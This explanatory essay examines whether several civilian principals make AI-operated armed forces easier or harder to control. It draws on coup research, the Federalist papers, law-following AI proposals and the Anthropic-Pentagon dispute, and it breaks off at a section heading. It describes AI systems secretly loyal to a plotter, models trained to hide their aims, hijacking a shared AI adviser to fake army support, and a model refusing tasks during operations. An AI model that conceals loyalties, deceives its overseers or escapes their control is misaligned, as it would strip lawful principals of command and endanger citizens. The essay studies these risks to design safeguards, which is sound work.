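# Whether Several Civilian Principals Make AI-Operated Forces More or Less Controllable

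## Armed forces that answer to more than one civilian authority

In a constitutional state, soldiers take orders from civilians, often in more than one institution. A president may deploy a fleet, while the legislature decides how many ships the navy has, which weapons they carry and whether to fund next year's fuel. Both can summon the admiral and demand an explanation. The United States has divided military authority this way since 1789, on the view that an army controlled by a single person or institution endangers everyone else. Armed forces are now handing parts of their work to artificial intelligence, which raises the question of whether divided authority makes an AI-operated force easier or harder to control.

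In political science and economics, an *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, a person or body with authority to direct the agent and hold it to account. In the example, the president and the legislature are principals and the navy is their agent. Principals who share authority are *divided principals* only when they want different things from the agent, for example if the president wants the fleet to stay on station and the legislature wants it home. An AI system that plans missions or steers drones can also be an agent. In an *AI-operated force*, AI systems carry out most of the planning, command and fighting that soldiers now do.

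An agent usually knows more about what it did than its principal does, which is a difficulty even when there is only one principal. When there are several, some also know less than others. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether AI had selected the school as a target. Military Times reported that American investigators had concluded that US forces probably carried out the strike, but the Pentagon has not released their findings. A president can get those findings within the hour, while legislators in the minority can do little more than ask for them.

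### Presidents, parliaments and the same army

The American Constitution makes the president commander in chief but gives Congress the power to declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy, write the rules that govern the forces and fund them. Congress may not appropriate money for the army for more than two years at a time. The Senate confirms the defense secretary and senior officers. The president can veto a military bill, and two thirds of each chamber can override the veto. In practice the president directs day-to-day operations while Congress sets the size, equipment and legal limits of the force. The president and members of Congress serve fixed terms, and neither branch can dismiss the other over a policy disagreement (impeachment is for misconduct), so a dispute between them can last for years.

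In a parliamentary system, the executive and the legislature usually cannot stay divided over the armed forces for long. A British prime minister and cabinet stay in office only while they keep the confidence of the House of Commons, and the majority that keeps them there also passes their budgets and laws. When the Commons voted against military action in Syria in August 2013, David Cameron's government dropped the plan the same night. Had the dispute escalated, the Commons could have removed the government. Coalition partners still disagree, and in Germany the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad. But normally one side gives way, or voters and parties replace the cabinet, so the armed forces do not answer for long to two opposed authorities that are both secure in office.

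### Five abilities

*Controllability* here means the ability of lawful principals to start, direct, stop and re-instruct a force, and to keep anyone else from doing so. Starting a force means getting it to act when a lawful order comes. Directing it means choosing where it acts, against whom and within what limits. Stopping it means halting an action under way, including by units that have lost radio contact. Re-instructing it means changing what it will do from then on. If principals halt an operation on Monday and it resumes on Tuesday under the old orders, they have stopped the force but not re-instructed it. American policy uses the word more narrowly. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI uses it for the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action.

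The fifth ability is keeping usurpers out. A usurper might be a mutinous general, a foreign intruder in the network, an official who exceeds his powers or the company that wrote the software. CSIS recommends that the military own the software that coordinates its drones, partly to insulate it from the decisions of a company's chief executive.

An arrangement that improves one of these abilities can damage another. Suppose a force accepts any new order, including an order to stop, only with codes from two officials. If a thief has a one in ten chance of stealing each code, and the thefts are independent, he has a one in a hundred chance of getting both. Requiring the second code therefore makes usurpation ten times less likely. But suppose each official is also unreachable one hour in ten, again independently. A stop order that needed only one particular official would fail 10% of the time,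 while one that needs both fails 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19). Requiring both codes nearly doubles the time during which nobody can lawfully halt the force. The numbers are only illustrative, but the conflict is real, so calling a force "more controllable" is meaningless without specifying which ability has improved.

### How far automation has gone

As of late 2026, AI helps several armed forces find targets, plan operations and manage supplies. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces the American effort to Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to recognize and classify objects in surveillance data. The paper's foreign cases include Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which search satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targets, and a Chinese university team that had a commercial language model generate military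 simulations. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a permanent programme in March 2026.

A newer American project, Agent Network, uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), states that the system "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is the department's description of its own product, and it does not establish how often a commander with seconds to read a list of options will reject all of them.

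In weapons policy "autonomous" has a stricter sense. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule, applies the term to weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, by CSIS's estimate, yet hitting one target with one small drone typically takes three to six people: a pilot, a sensor operator, a payload engineer and a commander who makes the decision. CSIS concluded in mid-2026 that no one had fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drones themselves, though Russia had come closest. The same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, which appears to contradict that conclusion. Kateryna Bondar, the paper's co-author, was still making the more cautious judgement around the start of December, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian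 Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

No armed force is yet fully AI-operated, but the Pentagon's budget request shows how quickly it wants to move in that direction. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which is meant to develop, test and field uncrewed systems in large numbers, replaced the Biden administration's Replicator drone programme late in 2025 and started with $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much.

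Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of that sum was to come through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The administration was relying on a bill that Congress had not written. Congress's ordinary spending bills left the money out, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for DAWG. In October, three weeks before the Democrats won both chambers, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still tying roughly $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems to a reconciliation bill, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026).

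On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task, and they mostly fight with what the army, navy and other services buy. The new command would have "service-like authorities", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), so it could also shape what the forces buy. The plans describe something closer to a supplier than a robot army under one general. Its job is to build autonomous systems and provide them across the military, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

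The command does not exist yet. An interim effort, Project Agincourt, has until 1 October 2027 to prepare it, and two months after the announcement the project's leaders issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Meanwhile, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* put DAWG's missions and money under a new manager but left its staff where they were. In October an assistant secretary said that a task force inside Special Operations Command was absorbing DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

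The planned command is also an example of one agent with two principals, the president and Congress. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes how authority over the command is divided. The president can create it under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth described may need a new statute, and the Senate's version of the 2027 defence authorization bill would create a similar command with weaker purchasing powers. A president could therefore set up the command but have little money for it to spend. The new majorities take their seats on 3 January 2027. In the meantime, a stopgap law, which Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) summarizes, holds spending at the previous year's level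 until 11 December and blocks most new programmes. Congress can keep an automated force from starting by doing nothing, but it is much harder to say whether it could stop one that was already running.

### What AI changes

Speed is the change that officers and legislators mention most. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in 2026 that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who approves a strike often lacks the time or information to challenge the system's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. Missile defence allows even less time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that he hoped a planned space-based interceptor could destroy a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, The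 Cipher Brief reported. That is too little time for a cabinet or legislature to deliberate, so the principals must agree beforehand on what they want from such a weapon and write it into the weapon's instructions.

Copying matters as much and gets less attention. Ten thousand copies of one program, given the same misleading picture, will probably all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers' mistakes would vary somewhat. The mistake may also be hard to foresee. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same commission that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can produce substantially different outputs. The principals can correct every copy in an afternoon, whereas retraining an army takes years, but a malicious change can spread just as quickly. Today's forces are far from that uniform. CSIS complains that every drone manufacturer ships its own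 control software and that each American service is building its own network, and it wants a common layer instead. A common layer would make the force easier to direct, but it would also give an intruder one system to break into instead of many.

The last change is the loss of people who can hesitate or refuse. The commission's hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an army squad leader who came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk in 2004. He caught the eye of one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold their fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Refusal has also protected governments. When four retired French generals seized Algiers in April 1961 to keep President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria, many conscripts heard his appeal on transistor radios and would not follow their officers, and the revolt collapsed within days. A usurper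 has to persuade human troops, but may not have to persuade anybody if he holds the codes to an AI-operated force. Soldiers are an imperfect safeguard, since soldiers also led the Algiers revolt, and engineers might build software that refuses unlawful orders. But somebody would have to specify which orders are unlawful, and divided principals may not agree.

There are three main positions on how civilians should hold authority over such a force. Advocates of divided control want several bodies to take part in every major decision, so that neither an overreaching leader nor anyone who captures a single office can use the force for private ends. Advocates of a single chain of command want one accountable official to give the orders, because a force whose masters disagree can choose which of them to obey, and a force in combat cannot wait for them to agree. Others think the number of principals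 matters less than the rule for combining their decisions, and favour letting any one of them halt the force but requiring all of them to agree before it escalates.

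## The case for dividing control

Advocates of divided control start with the fact that replacing soldiers with AI removes people who could refuse orders, as the conscripts did in Algiers. A ruler who turns an army on his own country needs soldiers to obey him, and officials and workers to keep the country running. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that this dependence spreads power through every society, including dictatorships, and that advanced AI could end it.

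A plotter can seize power with only part of the army. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have been enough when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Davidson explained why in Daniel Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture the radio station and announce that the army is behind them, and if nobody contradicts the announcement, it tends to come true. Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. An automated force might lack this protection. Davidson said that if a tenth of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest defaulted to inaction in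 a constitutional crisis, that tenth would be enough to carry out a coup.

A military force can come to obey a leader's illegal orders without anyone having planned it. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival power is rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander in chief, and the officials are in a hurry. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that make a coup possible. American officers also answer to both the law and the president, but military law ranks the two, and an officer must refuse a plainly unlawful order. Davidson told Filan that it might be entirely legal today to program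 military robots simply to follow the commander in chief.

### Many hands and rival wills

Forethought proposes that no individual should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and sketches two ways to arrange this. One keeps the existing chain of command and puts each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so a general can move a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets large groups of weapons act together, but only on orders that several senior officials have approved. Bigger changes of objective could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on using autonomous weapons against citizens at home, which would leave any human insurrection to a human army. It says it is very unsure which rules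 would work best.

The number of commanders needed depends on how small a force can stage a coup. If Davidson is right that a tenth of the machines is enough, each commander must control less than a tenth, so there must be at least eleven commanders, and they must not conspire. Fewer could be enough if the other machines would resist a coup instead of standing idle, but somebody would then have to decide in advance what counts as a coup.

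Both arrangements require many people, but neither strictly requires divided principals, because every officer and approving official could belong to the executive branch and owe his post to the president. The case for rival institutions needs an older argument, which appears in *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the American Constitution. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, but historians generally credit James Madison.) To stop one branch of government from absorbing the powers of the others, Madison proposed giving the people who run each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the rest. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. This check works even if a senator defends the Senate's share of the war powers only to protect his own importance.

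Madison's argument suits an AI-operated force because it relies on resistance from the people who give the orders, who remain human even when AI replaces the soldiers. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch and wanted to split it in two, whereas Forethought worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. The mechanism is the same whichever office is the strongest, but it requires the branches to be independent of one another. Madison wanted each branch to have "a will of its own", with as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. He warned that the independence of judges or presidents would be "merely nominal" if they depended on the legislature for their pay.

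### Machines that refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. This would replace the refusals that used to come from human soldiers. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so serves their principals.

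One story set in 2032 illustrates the danger. President Palmer, who is losing to Senator Stephens in the polls, secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate Stephens. A human officer who received that order would have to consider the risk of a murder charge. Nobody can jail an AI "henchman", an agent that avoids a crime only when the crime might cause trouble for its principal. If the president is immune from prosecution for military orders, as some American lawyers interpret a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, that restraint largely disappears. The order would still be unlawful, so a law-following agent would refuse it.

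O'Keefe and colleagues assume a single human principal for simplicity, but their proposal amounts to a form of divided control. Legislatures write the law and courts interpret it, so a force that follows the law answers to both whenever the president gives an order. Neither has to convene or even know about the order. Committees of approving officials lack this advantage because someone has to reach the officials before they can approve an order.

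It is difficult to decide who should interpret the law for AI agents. An agent that relied on its own reading might act on eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many of the rules that bind the executive never come before a court. American presidents also claim authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the use of agents that sometimes reject the president's interpretation. They also worry that a single district judge might change every agent's behaviour with one ruling, and suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges drawn at random from around the country. Forethought warns that if a military AI deferred completely to a court or committee, that body could stage a coup itself. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of a president.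 Forethought would rather have the AI predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, but admits that this standard is less well defined.

Gaps in the law would remain even if an AI system obeyed it perfectly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale, and that legal tests such as intent are hard to apply to machines. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarize discussions among more than forty scholars and do not try to state a consensus. The proposal for law-following AI is still a research programme that no army could adopt as it stands.

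### Usurpers, hidden loyalties and honest mistakes

A second principal can protect against a usurper, detect a hidden loyalty or correct an honest error. These benefits require different powers, and a legislature might be able to provide one without the others, but people who favour division tend not to distinguish between them.

A second principal protects against a usurper only if it shares in command. It must either hold part of the force separately or have the power to withhold consent, so that whoever captures one office, by theft or by election, still cannot use the whole force. A committee that may only inspect and report is not enough, because a usurper can ignore its reports. As with the two codes, the power to withhold consent can also delay a lawful order to halt.

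Overseers need access and expertise, but not a veto, to detect a secretly loyal AI system, which appears to serve the army but actually serves someone else. Forethought thinks the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company, who could have the company's AI systems build the loyalty into each new generation until one reached the armed forces. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims, though the deception is still crude and easy to discover. To find subtler deception, Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's inner workings and training data, and ideally the code that produced it. A single commander could also hire auditors, but he could dismiss them, and he would have a strong motive to do so if the system were secretly loyal to him.

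How much a second overseer helps depends on whether it investigates independently. If one audit has a 50% chance of catching a hidden loyalty, two independent audits have a 75% chance. If the second overseer only reads the first one's findings, the chance stays at 50%, and both overseers may feel safer than they are.

Forethought is less useful on honest mistakes, since its subject is people who seize power on purpose. Its most relevant recommendation is that many independent parties test military AI before deployment, because even sensible rules can fail dangerously in unusual cases. For instance, a machine that may fire on foreign invaders but never on citizens could mistake one for the other. Principals who worry about different things will probably test for different failures. A general may check whether the weapon works when the enemy jams its signals, while a legislator may check whether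 it would fire on a crowd in her district. But if both principals must approve new instructions, the veto that lets either one stop a usurper can also block the correction of a known error.

The case for dividing control is therefore strongest on usurpation and detection. On error, it supports having a second principal review decisions much more strongly than giving that principal a veto.

### Second principals in name only

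Requiring the president, the defence secretary and the leader of the Senate to consent to a major order might still leave the decision to the president. The president chose the secretary and can dismiss him. The Senate leader may belong to the president's party and owe his position to the president's supporters. Madison counted on an officeholder's interests being tied to his office, but a party can tie them to the president instead. He also hoped that a large republic would contain too many interests for an oppressive majority to form easily, but that is much less reassuring when there are two disciplined national parties. When one party holds both the presidency and Congress, the formal number of principals is a poor guide to how many would resist.

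As a partial remedy, Forethought proposes sharing information about the most capable AI systems with legislators from all the major parties. An opposition has a motive to look for hidden loyalties even when the majority would rather not know. The House Democrats who asked whether AI had selected the school in Minab had that motive, but they had no right to the findings. Giving the minority its own auditors and access would preserve the benefit of detection under one-party government, but it would not stop a usurper whose party controlled every office with a veto.

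Rivals who distrust each other can still fail together if they depend on the same source. In a *correlated failure*, the same error or corruption affects several principals at once, so their checks are not independent. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel consult the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at the same moment that a coup already has the army's support. The plotters in Singh's book needed a radio station to reach everyone at once. A country with only one advanced AI project has the same weakness, because the president's analysts and the legislature's auditors would both rely on its systems. If those systems were secretly loyal to someone, each could falsely report that the others were trustworthy.

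Forethought wants several companies to supply military AI, so that nobody could stage a coup by subverting one supplier. It recognizes that this fails if all the suppliers designed their products with the same underlying AI. Divided principals face a similar problem, because separate elections and offices do not give them separate sources of information. A legislature would have to pay for its own experts and, where it could, its own AI systems, and both would need to be nearly as good as the executive's.

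### Removing the checks first

A determined leader might dismantle the division of control before using the force. Davidson told Filan that in an executive coup, an elected leader gradually strips away the limits on his own power, usually by filling courts and legislatures with loyalists. He considers Venezuela the clearest complete example. A rule requiring a judge's consent would not have delayed such a leader for long once he had chosen the judges.

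Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but offers several replies. A leader cannot remove some safeguards alone. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, for example, and other powerful people might defend shared authority because they would lose by its end. Safeguards that impose little burden are also harder to abolish on the pretext of efficiency. Many leaders would seize power if they already had the means, but would not spend years acquiring them. And since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have reason to agree now that no one should.

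The point about opportunists is the most persuasive, because the safeguards need only make the first step conspicuous and difficult, not survive a serious attack. The claim that some safeguards are beyond a leader's reach is weaker. A government can change suppliers or threaten the one it has, and a coalition can defend shared authority only while its members still have some power of their own. Forethought expects scrutiny to fall in wartime and other crises, so a leader who wanted to remove the checks could wait for one, and emergency powers might make the removal lawful.

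Whether a president can take away the legislature's veto depends heavily on when he tries. Forethought wants the safeguards in place before AI can give a plotter meaningful help. While people still make up most of an army, a legislature that objects to losing its veto can hope that many soldiers will take its side. If the force already obeys the president alone, the legislature can object but has nobody to enforce its objection.

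## The case for a single chain of command

When a force's civilian principals disagree, something has to determine which of them it obeys. Advocates of a single chain of command want the constitution to settle this in advance by naming one person. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument in March 1788, in the same series of essays in which Madison defended the separation of powers. In *Federalist 70* he argued that one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that a group has less of each as its numbers grow. In *Federalist 74* he argued that directing a war demands "the exercise of power by a single hand" more than any other task of government.

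Hamilton cared about blame as well as speed. If several people share executive power, each can claim that the others overruled him, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. He opposed a committee of presidents, or a president who needed a council's consent, but he did not oppose Congress. He wrote that disagreement is often useful in a legislature because haste does more harm there than delay. In *Federalist 69* he also assured readers that Congress would declare wars and raise armies. The president would therefore command a force that Congress had created and could stop funding.

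Modern lawyers have extended Hamilton's argument to the military as an organization. In *Administration of War*, Yoo (2009) quotes both essays and treats the armed forces as the largest federal agency. Yoo had defended broad presidential war powers while serving in the Justice Department under George W. Bush. American lawyers have long argued over whether a president must be free to fire the heads of civilian agencies, since an official who cannot be fired has less reason to obey. Yoo thinks the president has a stronger hold on the military, whichever side is right about those agencies. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, which guarantees his power to give officers binding orders and, on Yoo's reading, seems to let him promote, demote and reassign them too.

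Defenders of Congress's powers reply that Congress creates the agencies and may therefore regulate how presidents run them. Their argument is stronger for the military, because the Constitution also lets Congress write rules for the forces. The constitutional text alone does not settle the dispute, so the case for a single chain of command depends largely on whether it works better.

### Why one commander might control a force better

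*Unity of command*, the rule that all forces on one task answer to a single commander, exists to prevent contradictory orders. Investigators counted confused or divided command among the causes of the disasters at Pearl Harbor in 1941 and Desert One, the failed hostage rescue in Iran, in 1980. Suppose a president orders a fleet of armed drones to keep a strait open, and a legislative committee with equal authority orders it not to fire. A human admiral would ask both to resolve the conflict. An AI system could ask too, but if a fast boat is approaching, it must decide whether to fire before they answer. Its decision will depend on a priority that its developers chose or that its training happened to produce. A single commander can also contradict himself, but then the system can simply follow his latest order.

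A single chain also leaves a dissatisfied agent with nobody else to turn to. During the Korean War, President Truman wanted to confine the fighting to Korea, while General Douglas MacArthur wanted to carry it into China. MacArthur wrote to the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, who read the letter to the House, and Truman dismissed the general in April 1951. In a later speech that Yoo quotes, MacArthur questioned whether officers owed their first loyalty to people who "temporarily exercise the authority of the executive branch". Yoo worries less about coups than about officers who pursue their own policies, sometimes by dividing the politicians above them. An AI agent with two overseers might likewise side with whichever gave it more freedom. With one overseer, it could still disobey, but it couldn't defend its disobedience by citing another overseer's orders.

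Shared consent takes time, and there is almost none when an interceptor must destroy a missile within 90 seconds of launch. In a single chain, command can pass to a deputy without waiting for a second signature. In the earlier example of the two codes, each official was unreachable one hour in ten, and a stop order that needed both failed 19% of the time. If a code from either the official or his deputy is enough for any order, a stop order fails only when both are unreachable, or 1% of the time. But this arrangement is less secure, because a thief with a one in ten chance of stealing each code now needs only one, which raises his chance of success from 1% to 19%.

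Blame matters more when machines do the fighting, because everyone involved can shift it elsewhere. The officer who approved a strike can blame the software's recommendation, and the supplier can blame the way the officer used it. Two civilian authorities that wrote the machine's instructions together can blame each other. With one commander, voters at least know whose instructions the machine was supposed to follow.

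### The American memorandum of June 2026

The Trump administration has adopted this view for military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, attributes public trust in the forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the troops. It defines the chain as a succession of individuals who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties when their organizations use AI.

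The most concrete demands concern suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head may grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to two of the president's assistants. Trump also told agencies to bring in AI models from several suppliers, which makes it easier to drop any one supplier.

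Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its rule on autonomous weapons, and told it to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in 2023, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Its procedures are meant to ensure that the weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow for termination, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no known public report of a new version, so it is unclear whether respecting the chain of command will mean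 tighter control over the weapons or only fewer limits on the people who command them.

### Whether a supplier may hold a veto

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, observers largely see the demand that agencies drop uncooperative suppliers as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Negotiations failed because Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". On 27 February 2026, Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's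 supply chain. On 3 March, Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply chain risk, which let the Pentagon exclude it from defence contracts.

The Pentagon's main argument is that commanders must know beforehand whether a system will work. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Steptoe, the Pentagon cited one agency where Claude would not answer researchers and a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms of use. Officials feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology a mission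 depends on.

In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* described Anthropic's position that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role and that the government had to accept those limits if it wanted the product. Seventeen former national security officials backed the company in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes their filing, in which they argued that no developer could keep a promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring such a designation.

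Calling Anthropic's limits a veto blurs the difference between setting contract terms and blocking an order during an operation. The government knows the contract terms beforehand and can avoid them by buying elsewhere. But a model that refuses a task during an operation, or a company that can switch the model off remotely, could block a lawful order when it is too late to find a replacement. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. That left mainly the refusals that Anthropic could build in through training or a later update. The firm adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the government complained about.

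Two courts have reached different results under two statutes. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" and set aside the designation under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Her permanent injunction still blocks that designation.

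On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as such manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had wanted protection from foreign saboteurs, not from an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. The majority also excused as harmless error the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedure before excluding Anthropic, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion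 Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts for now. On 13 October, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request still appears to be pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

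A supplier is not a civilian principal, whatever the courts decide. The Constitution gives no company authority over the armed forces. Voters do not elect a company's directors, the Senate does not confirm them, and the government can end the contract that gives the company its influence. The Pentagon's Emil Michael welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". An advocate of divided control could agree, since a company that could switch off an army at will would be usurping power.

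The argument against a supplier's veto does not apply to Congress, which has its own constitutional authority. If Congress banned AI from fully autonomous weapons, that use would be unlawful, so a demand for "all lawful use" would not cover it. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the dispute left open whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what the military may do with AI. He thinks the authority to set the limits belongs with Congress.

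### The person at the top

A single chain of command is only as safe as the person at the top. Whoever wins, steals or inherits that office controls the whole force, and if the rightful holder turns against the constitution, the chain transmits his orders as efficiently as before. Hamilton's generation had some protection against this because a president had to act through many other people. Madison estimated in *Federalist 46* that a national army could not exceed 30,000 men, and that nearly half a million armed citizens in the state militias would oppose it if it threatened their liberty. A militia might be of little use against an AI-operated force.

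The requirement that orders be lawful, which advocates can cite in reply, is a weak limit if the president's own lawyers decide what is lawful. In August 2002 the Justice Department issued an opinion, drafted largely by Yoo, that defined torture very narrowly and so widened what interrogators could do. Some military lawyers objected to the administration's reasoning before the department withdrew the opinion in 2004. An AI system that treated the executive's interpretation as law would have changed its behaviour as soon as someone entered the new opinion.

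Hamilton's argument also requires somebody who can act on the blame. Everyone knows who commands the American forces that probably struck the school in Minab, but the House Democrats who asked about AI's role could not compel an answer. Their party will be able to issue subpoenas once it controls the committees in January. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to particular weapons.

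The White House memorandum does little to help outsiders hold commanders to account. Whenever it names a recipient for a report, that recipient is an executive branch official, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. Judges may also hesitate to intervene, especially in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's designation, it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Voters cannot punish a president at the polls if the Constitution bars that president from running again.

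Defenders of a single chain can accept these objections and still keep a single commander. Congress could investigate, fund and impeach without giving orders, which is close to Hamilton's design and would preserve much of the speed and clarity of one person's command. But while human officers stop obeying a president once they learn he is no longer in office, machines need someone to cancel his codes and issue new ones to his successor. If only the president can do that, a president convicted by the Senate or defeated by the voters could keep control of the force by refusing. Someone outside the chain must therefore be able to transfer the force to a new commander, which makes them a second principal.

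## The case for easy halting and hard escalation

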